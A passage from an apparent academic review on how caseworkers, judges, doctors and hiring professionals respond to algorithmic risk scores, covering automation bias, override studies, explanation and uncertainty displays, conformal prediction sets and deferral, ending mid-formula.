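The main reply is that an agency without the tool still has to make decisions, often by a cruder rule or unaided discretion. Wang and colleagues discuss a version of this reply from Johnson and Zhang's paper on government programmes, which argues that officials typically choose facts that seem relevant, such as income and number of children, turn them into categories and combine them into a rule. Officials rarely test whether the rule achieves its purpose, and well-organised groups can get their own category added. Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could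 test their rules, and that simple formulas people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

They illustrate their case with an imaginary American state that replaces its minimum driving age of 16 with a risk model. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while giving licences to 10% more of them. But families move to neighbourhoods that improve their children's scores, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. The example is persuasive, but an age limit is also a very crude prediction, since it refuses every careful 15-year-old. Its advantages are that everyone understands it, families can't get around it by moving, and everyone eventually reaches it.

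Categories can also reflect values that a risk score leaves out. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority to older people, who were at higher risk, and to health workers, partly to recognize the danger they had faced. People could debate these priorities and estimate when their turn would come. Wang and colleagues also suggest using lotteries among qualified applicants to allocate places, such as those at colleges, but concede that lotteries may not suit bail decisions. They accept that a predictive tool may be legitimate if every alternative has the same problems or causes other serious harm.

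Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers because power over people always needs justification. By the same principle, judges who rely on discretion and officials who apply categories should justify their power too. An agency could begin by comparing a predictive tool with its existing procedure on the same cases, much as Perdomo and colleagues compared individual predictions with school-level ones in Wisconsin.

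## What people do when they see the score

Testing a tool on past cases shows how an agency would do if its staff always followed the tool, but they often don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi split what a judge responds to into three parts. $X$ is the recorded facts that the tool also uses, such as age and charges. $U$ is relevant facts missing from the data, such as a defendant's remorse. $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The tool's prediction is $\hat Y_M=f(X)$, and the judge's is $\hat Y_H=g(X,U,\varepsilon)$.

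A simple way to describe what happens when the judge sees the tool's prediction is a weighted average:

$$\hat Y_{\text{final}}=(1-w)\,\hat Y_H+w\,\hat Y_M.$$

Here $w$ is the weight placed on advice. If a caseworker first puts a child's risk at 20%, sees a prediction of 50% and settles on 35%, then $w$ is (35 − 20)/(50 − 20), or 0.5. The weight should be low when the person has important information that the tool doesn't use, and high when the person's own estimate is mostly noise.

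### Telling the patterns apart

Giving a tool's advice a high or low weight therefore doesn't show by itself that someone is using the tool badly. Researchers describe three patterns of misuse. People show automation bias when they follow a tool's output even though other available information shows it to be wrong. This includes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the tool raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alarm. People show algorithm aversion when they discount a tool's advice, typically after seeing it err, even when relying on it would lead to better decisions. In selective agreement, people accept advice that supports what they already wanted to do and find fault with the rest.

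Two rates help distinguish them. One is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the tool's answer when it is right. The other is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the tool is wrong.

| Pattern | Switches to correct advice | Resists wrong advice | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Often | Rarely | The person had information showing that the advice was wrong |
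| Algorithm aversion | Rarely | Often | The person gives equally good advice from a human more weight |
| Selective agreement | When it suits their views | When it doesn't suit their views | Their views affect their choices more with the tool than without it |
| Good use | Often | Often | None |

To demonstrate selective agreement, a study also needs a comparison group with no tool, which is easy to overlook. People who ignore a tool will still agree with it more often when its predictions match their own views, so only that comparison can show whether the tool changed their decisions.

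*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) observes that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable right answer, such as diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in tasks that involve forecasting behaviour. One likely reason is that even a tool that gives the right probabilities seems to make many mistakes when it forecasts behaviour. If it correctly gives 100 defendants a 30% chance of missing court, about 30 will miss it, and a judge may remember those cases as the tool's errors.

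### Two hiring experiments

European law requires human oversight of high-stakes AI systems, partly to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight does prevent it. They first had volunteers in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much money to return to a lender. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of these volunteers and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

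Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A third group saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told the two groups with models which kind they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

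The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they showed no bias against men but were still biased by nationality. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

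Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low weight on advice as algorithm aversion. But participants got no feedback showing that the model had made mistakes, and nobody received the same advice from a person, so they may have discounted advice of any kind. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Preferences did still matter, but they affected choices about as much with either model as with none. The models therefore don't seem to have made people act on their prejudices more, although the theory of selective agreement predicts that they would.

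People followed biased advice much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). In this University of Washington study, 528 participants screened résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the work histories for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. They simulated the AI recommendations, basing some on the biases of real language models. For high-status jobs, for instance, the moderately biased recommendations favoured white over Black candidates about 84% of the time.

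Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so even when the bias went against common stereotypes. In some conditions, the bias also affected people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

Biased advice shifted choices in both experiments, so the results differ mainly in the size of the effect. The most plausible reason is that participants had different information besides the advice. The résumés were about equally good, so participants could follow a recommendation without obviously choosing a worse candidate. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. These professionals had just said which of these traits they valued, and they had money at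 stake. The experiments also used different measures. Wilson and colleagues looked at whether most of a participant's three choices came from one group, which can change if the participant changes a single choice.

Two other explanations seem weaker. The warning about discrimination can't explain much, since the professionals didn't follow the fair model any more than the generic one. Professional experience probably doesn't explain much either, because Wilson and colleagues found that experience with hiring made no difference.

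The Washington result may not strictly be automation bias, because choosing one of two equally good candidates isn't a mistake that participants could have caught by reading the résumés. The evidence of bias was in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only four sets of candidates. A recruiter who checks recommendations one at a time could likewise find each one reasonable and still discriminate by following them.

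### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical cases usually have a right answer, which makes it easier to measure the effect of bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

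Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Half of the recommendations in the altered set had errors, so the difference on those cases would be about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the rest.

The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Some doctors in the group with errors would have misdiagnosed those cases on their own, so they did worse only because they lacked the help of correct advice. The trial therefore shows that errors in the advice lead to worse diagnoses, but it can't show how much of the difference came from automation bias.

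*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each, before and after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%), so they were clearly not following the model blindly, but they gave up a correct answer in the other 17.

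Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Checking sources therefore protects doctors from errors that the sources don't support, but may make errors more convincing when the sources seem to support them. However, the researchers didn't randomize how convincing the sources were, and wrong answers with plausible sources may come up more often on hard questions, where doctors have less reason to trust their own answers.

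In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, most of them with help from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, the share of radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis ranged from 25% to 80%, depending largely on how the advice was presented. These figures somewhat overstate the model's influence, because some radiologists would have made the same mistake without it.

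Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

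Current language models are stronger than GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o, so they should give wrong advice less often. That lowers the total harm, but doctors may be no better at recognizing the errors that remain.

### A glitch at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its child-protection score in August 2016. Like the one in Colorado, it runs from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the tool flags the report, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

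Workers did not follow the displayed score blindly, which would have meant investigating families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct. Among families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

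The workers could notice the errors because they heard the allegation and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired later would do as well.

People who ignored the score would also seem to correct its errors, but the tool did affect decisions. Workers investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a flag before the launch and 71% afterwards. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis by the same researchers, attributes this change mostly to the flag. Apart from the flag, decisions depended on the score about as much as they had before the launch, when nobody could see it. The rule about supervisors may therefore have influenced workers more than the score did.

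The later analysis also found that workers had a slight automation bias towards mistaken flags. Leaving the flags aside, families whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation compared with similar families whose correct score was the same and was displayed accurately. If workers had merely corrected the error, the odds would have been equal. The glitch didn't affect families at random, so those affected probably differed in ways that made workers more worried about them. The comparison is still good evidence that workers don't follow the score blindly, but it is a less reliable measure of how well they catch errors.

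Workers' decisions also produced smaller racial gaps than the tool alone would have. Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), found that investigation rates for Black and white children differed by 9% under the workers' decisions, against 20% if the county had followed the score automatically. Workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. However, Fogliato and colleagues found that racial gaps were about the same after the tool's launch as before it, so the tool didn't help workers narrow them.

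### Caseworkers explaining a score away

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of teams in the Colorado county discussing 207 reports. Some of the reports went to teams that could see a score. These teams discussed each report before looking up its score, which they sometimes tried to guess first. The score changed their decision only twice. In one case, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider injuries that it had been unsure about. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to ask colleagues who were already assessing the family to look into the new allegation.

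Nobody questioned the score when it agreed with the team's view, but when it disagreed, the workers usually looked for what was wrong with the tool. This is close to selective agreement, except that some of their reasons were good. The tool had no information about the allegation or about a parent having recently stopped taking medication. Other reasons were mistaken. One worker attributed a score to a parent's arrest for drunk driving, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records.

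The workers may also have misread the middle of the scale. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", as if removal were about as likely as not. In the version of the tool that Grimon and Mills describe, even a score of 15 meant only a 14% chance of removal.

These recordings come from the first months of the tool's use in one county, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. The recordings still suggest that a score has little effect when it arrives after a team has made up its mind. This may help explain why different scores hardly changed admission decisions in the university experiment by Lee and colleagues, although nobody recorded what the admissions officers discussed.

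### Overrides in court

Judges often override risk tools, and some of the best-known studies suggest that they do so unevenly. In Kentucky, judges were supposed to start from a lenient default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but they could override it. Alex Albright found in a 2019 working paper, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, that the racial gap in detention grew after the tool was introduced, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

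The first reason can create a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in one county follow the lenient default for 80% of defendants and judges in another for 60%. If 80 of every 100 white defendants but only 20 of every 100 Black defendants live in the first county, and the rest live in the second, then 76% of white defendants and 64% of Black defendants get the default.

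The second reason is more troubling but harder to interpret. Judges see facts that the score omits, and those facts could differ between Black and white defendants with the same score. But prejudice would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the override rates alone which explanation is right.

In 2003, Virginia introduced a tool to help judges find low-risk offenders they could divert from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations, and in predictable ways. Age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants got longer ones. The tool's influence also declined over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

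Some of these overrides may reflect different priorities rather than bad predictions. A judge may, for example, want to spare a person with a job and a family the damage of prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool every time would have reduced imprisonment and shortened sentences, but slightly increased reoffending. So whether the judges' overrides made things worse depends partly on how one weighs prison against crime. The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to justify this way.

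### When the score changes the priorities

A score can also change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public make simulated government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Seeing a risk score led participants to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Green and Chen warn that this shift could widen racial disparities.

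Suppose, for example, that a judge thinks a needless detention is three times as bad as a missed court date. The judge should then detain only people whose risk of missing court is above 3/(3+1), or 75%. If seeing a score makes the judge consider missed dates as bad as needless detentions, the threshold falls to 50%. A defendant with a 60% risk would then go to jail, even though the judge had estimated that risk correctly all along.

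Researchers have to ask people for both a risk estimate and a decision to separate this effect from the weight people place on advice. Most studies of real agencies record only the decision. Green and Chen's participants were not officials, and officials may have firmer views about what matters. But Eiermann and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of a similar effect in the Colorado trial. Seeing scores seemed to make workers there slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families, with no matching change for low-risk ones.

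### Which overrides help

If all errors are equally bad, overriding a tool's recommendations improves decisions overall only when more than half of the overrides correct a mistake. Suppose a tool recommends the right action in 80 of 100 cases, and a judge overrides it in 20 cases picked at random. About 16 of those recommendations were right and 4 were wrong, so the number of right decisions falls from 80 to about 68. For the overrides to help, the tool would have to be wrong in more than 10 of the 20 cases the judge picks, which is more than two and a half times its usual error rate.

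*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released.

Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who didn't both looked beyond the score, but only the better judges picked out facts that mattered. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a later version of the study added details from case files that the algorithm lacked. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct.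 The sample had only 62 judges, so the better group was small.

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had similar advantages. They had correct records, the caller's account, and experience of judging cases without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that, in earlier research, time pressure and complex tasks tended to increase over-reliance on tools, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced automation bias. Even a conscientious person is unlikely to override a tool well with only the tool's own inputs and a minute to look at them.

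People also need to find out whether their overrides were right. The professionals in the European experiment complained in interviews that they got no such feedback, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. If one of the worse bail judges wrongly jails people for having an out-of-state address, the judge never learns whether they would have come to court, and can go on making the mistake for years. A court could have judges record a reason for each override. It could then check whether released defendants with out-of-state addresses missed court more often than other released defendants with the same score.

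## Ways of presenting the advice

The same prediction can reach a decision maker as a number, an instruction, a list of reasons or a set of possible answers, either before or after they have formed a view. An agency can change how it presents predictions without retraining its model, and the effect can be large. Among the radiologists who used GPT-4, for example, the number who repeated its wrong diagnoses depended largely on how the advice was presented.

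### A score, a recommendation or a default

A score leaves the decision maker to work out what to do. A recommendation names an action, and a default takes effect unless someone overrides it. Recommendations and defaults save work, but they make it more awkward to disagree.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put this awkwardness into a mathematical model. They assume that a judge who releases someone who then misses court suffers more if the tool had recommended detention. The judge may fear an audit or bad publicity, or may simply feel the loss more keenly. Let $c_D$ be the cost of a needless detention, $c_R$ the cost of a missed court date, and $\Delta$ the extra personal cost of a missed date when the tool recommended detention. After such a recommendation, the judge detains anyone whose risk is above

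$$\frac{c_D}{c_D+c_R+\Delta}.$$

With $c_D=3$, $c_R=1$ and $\Delta=2$, for example, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. The judge then jails a defendant with a 60% risk, even though that 60% already takes the tool's information into account. The judge gives too little weight to what only the judge knows, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. They propose recommending detention less often and having the tool output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, so that the judge decides without the added $\Delta$. Replacing recommendations with scores helps only partly, because people may read a high score as a recommendation.

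Some evidence from real decisions fits this theory. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study of bail by Albright, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. At the Allegheny hotline, where staff need a supervisor's approval to skip a flagged report, the flag seems to have influenced decisions more than the score did. When staff can freely ignore a recommendation, it may have very little effect. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, even though these were based on estimated treatment effects and so avoided the problem of ranking people by risk.

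A strong default is therefore a good way to change what staff do, but it improves their decisions only if the tool is right more often than they are when the two disagree.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

People who see a prediction first may start from it and adjust too little. Asking them to record their own judgement beforehand should make them look at the case properly. It also lets the agency count how often staff switch to correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice. But people may become attached to their first answer, as the Colorado teams seemed to when they discussed a report before looking up its score.

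Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos introduced prompts of this kind to research on AI advice in 2021, borrowing the idea of "cognitive forcing" from medicine. In their online experiment, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often with these prompts than when they got advice and an explanation straight away. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced how often they followed wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

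The poor ratings matter at work, where a caseworker might see the same prompt thirty times a day. Someone can also type a first judgement without much thought. Recent experiments with doctors don't settle whether advice should come before or after a person's own judgement. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the dermatology doctors answered before seeing the language model's advice, so no group saw the advice first.

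### Explanations

An explanation may list the facts that raised a score most, show similar past cases or state a rule. In principle, it should help people catch errors, since a bad reason suggests a bad prediction. Staff also want explanations. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, found this frustrating, and asked for more insight into how the system graded.

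The measured benefits of explanations are smaller than this demand suggests. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 11 comparisons between plain predictions and predictions with explanations. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a clear harm (−0.59) to a large benefit (0.74). Some of the variation probably arose because a few of the "explanations" only stated the model's confidence. People who got a prediction with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.59 standard deviations, but the prediction alone may account for that.

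Explanations can make people agree with a tool more often without helping them notice its errors, because they describe how the model calculated its prediction, and it calculates right and wrong predictions the same way. Suppose a court's tool shows that a defendant's risk score rose because of two missed court dates. That explanation is accurate and sounds sensible even if the defendant will come to court this time. The judge needs another fact to catch the error, such as that the defendant was in hospital on both dates.

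Explanations can raise staff's overall accuracy while making them catch fewer of a tool's errors. In an invented example, a tool gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and staff follow 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Their correct decisions rise from 56 to 70, but they catch only 6 of the tool's 20 errors instead of 8. An experiment that reported only accuracy would not reveal this decline. Schemmer and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

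The best contrary evidence comes from doctors. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate when GPT-4 gave its reasoning step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. This is probably because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan. Checking the cited sources seems to have protected the dermatology doctors similarly. So an explanation seems most useful when it points to something the person can check. A list of the most important inputs could also give a judge something to check, if the judge has time to ask about the missed dates.

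### Showing uncertainty

A good estimate of a model's uncertainty can still mislead people if the display doesn't suit the task. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a tool that predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer with a 95% interval. The interval might be so wide that it includes early cancer for many healthy patients, and doctors might then override the tool every time. The researchers suggest that a range covering the middle half of the predicted outcomes might work better, though it would miss the true value about half the time.

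When there are several possible answers, as in diagnosis, a tool can show a set of them instead of a range. Conformal prediction builds the set so that it contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who assesses photos of skin conditions remotely. Suppose the only possible diagnoses are melanoma, psoriasis and eczema.

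1. **Hold out labelled cases.** The developer sets aside 99 photos with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
2. **Score how badly each true answer fits.** The simplest score is 1 minus the model's probability for the true condition. If a patient had eczema and the model gave eczema 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. **Take a quantile.** With $n$ held-out cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the developer takes the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.8.
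4. **Show every answer that passes.** For a new patient, the tool lists each condition with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 20%.

| New patient | Melanoma | Psoriasis | Eczema | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4% | 90% | 6% | Psoriasis |
| Sam | 15% | 50% | 35% | Psoriasis, eczema |
| Tess | 25% | 40% | 35% | All three |

The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{new}\in C(X_{new})\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

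where $C(X_{new})$ is the set shown for the new patient and $Y_{new}$ is the true condition. The proof is short. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the score of their true condition is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the condition is in the set. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor model will produce large sets. The proof does fail if the population changes, for instance because the clinic starts seeing much older patients.

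The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of a clinic's next 1,000 patients have light skin and 100 have dark skin, and the set contains the true condition for 93% of the light-skinned patients but only 63% of the dark-skinned ones. The set then contains the true condition for 837 + 63 = 900 patients, so the guarantee holds exactly. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee 90% for each individual without assumptions about how the data arise, although some medical papers have described these sets as "personalised". Developers can aim for the same coverage in every group they specify in advance, but they need more data. The 90% is also an average over the different photos the developer could have held out. With only 99 held-out photos, the actual rate for one clinic could easily be a few percentage points above or below 90%.

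Prediction sets are less useful for yes-or-no outcomes. If every defendant has a 30% risk of missing court, a set with 90% coverage contains both "appears" and "misses court" for everyone, so the judge learns less from it than from the 30% figure.

### People deciding with sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such sets on 450 paid online participants. Participants had to identify an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The conformal sets contained the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-answer lists on all three tasks, including emotions,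 where they scored 59% versus 55%.

Most of the benefit came from cases where the set contained a single answer. The experiment had no group that saw the model's top answer with its probability, so it doesn't show that sets are better than this simpler display. The model alone was also more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks, with 67% accuracy on emotions. For objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets, people with sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

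An agency could go further and forbid answers outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tried this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, with 2,751 online participants who labelled distorted photos of animals, vehicles and household objects. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the model alone was right 85% of the time. People who had to choose from the set did better than people who could also pick another answer, so those who went outside the set lost more right answers than they gained.

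This result is a weak reason to restrict a doctor, because the volunteers had only the same photo as the model, whereas a doctor may have examined the patient. Also, when a strict set omits the true answer, the person using it is certain to be wrong, even if they would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep the frequency of this harm below a chosen limit. Using human answers from two earlier studies, they found a trade-off between limiting the harm and improving average accuracy.

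Hullman and colleagues' more basic criticism is that nobody has defined the best way to use a set. With a calibrated probability, a doctor who knows how bad each kind of error is can work out what to do. Suppose the doctor should refer anyone with at least a 10% chance of melanoma. If the model's probabilities are right, Sam has a 15% chance and should be referred, but his set leaves out melanoma. A doctor who treats the 90% as a fact about Sam would also put the chance that he has neither listed condition at 10%, when it is 15%. A doctor who treats the two listed conditions as equally likely would miss that psoriasis is more likely.

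Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and others that very cautious people, who want to limit the worst case, should find each action's worst result across the answers in the set and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Under this rule, Tess would go to a specialist but Sam would not. The simplest improvement might be to show probabilities next to the set, but many neural networks give unreliable probabilities, and correcting them for a long list of diagnoses takes a lot of data. This is one reason developers turned to sets. Sets may still help a busy doctor remember possibilities, and clinicians in one interview study said they would use them to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous.

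### Advice for the cases where people err

Developers usually build a tool to give the best answer it can on its own. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) argues that a tool should give the advice that most improves the person's decisions, which may differ from the tool's own best answer. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online hiring game in which 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants.

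Participants knew which job each applicant wanted. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of applicants for sales jobs and 40% of those for communications jobs. The algorithm had only each applicant's personality type, from A to E. The "predictive" version recommended hiring every type except A, because at least half of all applicants of each other type were good. But type E met that threshold only because of its engineers, whom participants already knew to hire. The "complementary" version was based only on sales and communications applicants, so it advised against hiring type E as well as type A.

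| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, withheld for types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, withheld for types B and C | 80.1% |

Changing the advice for one personality type raised the share of correct decisions by more than five percentage points. Withholding the predictive advice for types B and C, where participants could do better with what they knew about the job, also helped. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Noti and Chen, who found that people rely more on advice when they don't always get it. Adding withholding to the complementary advice didn't help, although a perfectly rational person would have done best with both. Participants may have found the combination too complicated.

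Complementary advice is wrong about type-E engineers and depends on people to overrule it, so staff who became used to following it would turn away good engineers. The game didn't test this risk. Its designers also knew exactly how job and personality determined who was good, but an employer would have to learn where its managers go wrong from past decisions, which don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

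Everyone who got advice also saw a note that the algorithm had no information about which job the applicant wanted. Such a note is easy to add and could prevent mistakes like that of the Colorado worker who attributed a score to an arrest the tool had no record of. But because everyone who got advice saw the note, the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

### Who took part in the experiments

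Few of these designs have been through a test at real work, and a plain score has the strongest support there.

| Design | Who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | Hotline teams, real reports | Children fared better in two randomized trials |
| Flag that needs approval to override | Hotline workers, real reports | More investigations, effect on children unclear |
| Recommended programme | Caseworkers, real jobseekers | Largely ignored |
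| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists, test cases | More accurate than with a bare diagnosis |
| Prompts for reflection | Online participants | Less wrong advice followed |
| Conformal sets | Online participants | More accurate than with fixed lists |
| Complementary or withheld advice | Online participants | More accurate than with plain predictions |

Online participants differ from professionals in ways that could change these results. They rarely know anything relevant that the researchers didn't tell them, they don't face audits or angry families, and they finish before a prompt becomes routine. Forcing people to choose from a set probably works better in these experiments than it would in a clinic, and the pressure to follow a recommendation is probably weaker than it would be in court. An agency that already uses a score could test this by presenting the score differently to randomly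 chosen teams, as the university did with its two admissions models.

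## Choosing which cases a person decides

Changing how a prediction is displayed still leaves a person to consider every case. An agency can instead let a model decide some cases and hand the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. This helps only if the person decides the deferred cases better than the model would have. The cases that a person decides better aren't always the ones where the model's predictions are least certain.

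### When a model should abstain

The simplest form of deferral is the reject option, under which a model gives no answer for some cases. C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters, worked out the best rule for it in papers from 1957 and 1970. The model should abstain whenever its expected error costs more than a review. With the same probability $p$ and error costs $c_{FN}$ and $c_{FP}$ as in the rule for setting thresholds, and a review that costs $d$, the model abstains if

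$$\min\{\,p\,c_{FN},\;(1-p)\,c_{FP}\,\}>d.$$

The two terms are the expected losses from not acting and from acting, and a model that has to answer picks the option with the smaller loss. For ovarian tumours, suppose again that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation, and that a review is 0.45 times as bad. The model then abstains when the chance of cancer is between 5% and 55%. If a review were more than 0.9 times as bad as a needless operation, the model would never abstain, because its expected loss from answering is highest at a 10% chance of cancer, where it is 0.9.

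Chow's rule requires correct probabilities and applies the same penalty to every review. But the real penalty includes the reviewer's mistakes, which are more likely on some cases than others. For example, a doctor who struggles with the same scans as the model adds little by reviewing them.

### Comparing the model with the person

Learning to defer takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. David Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed it further in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more answer that a classifier can give. Write $h(X)$ for the model's decision, $M$ for the person's, and $r(X)=1$ if the case goes to the person. The developer chooses $h$ and $r$ together to minimise

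$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(X))\,L(h(X),Y)+r(X)\,\{L(M,Y)+d\}\big],$$

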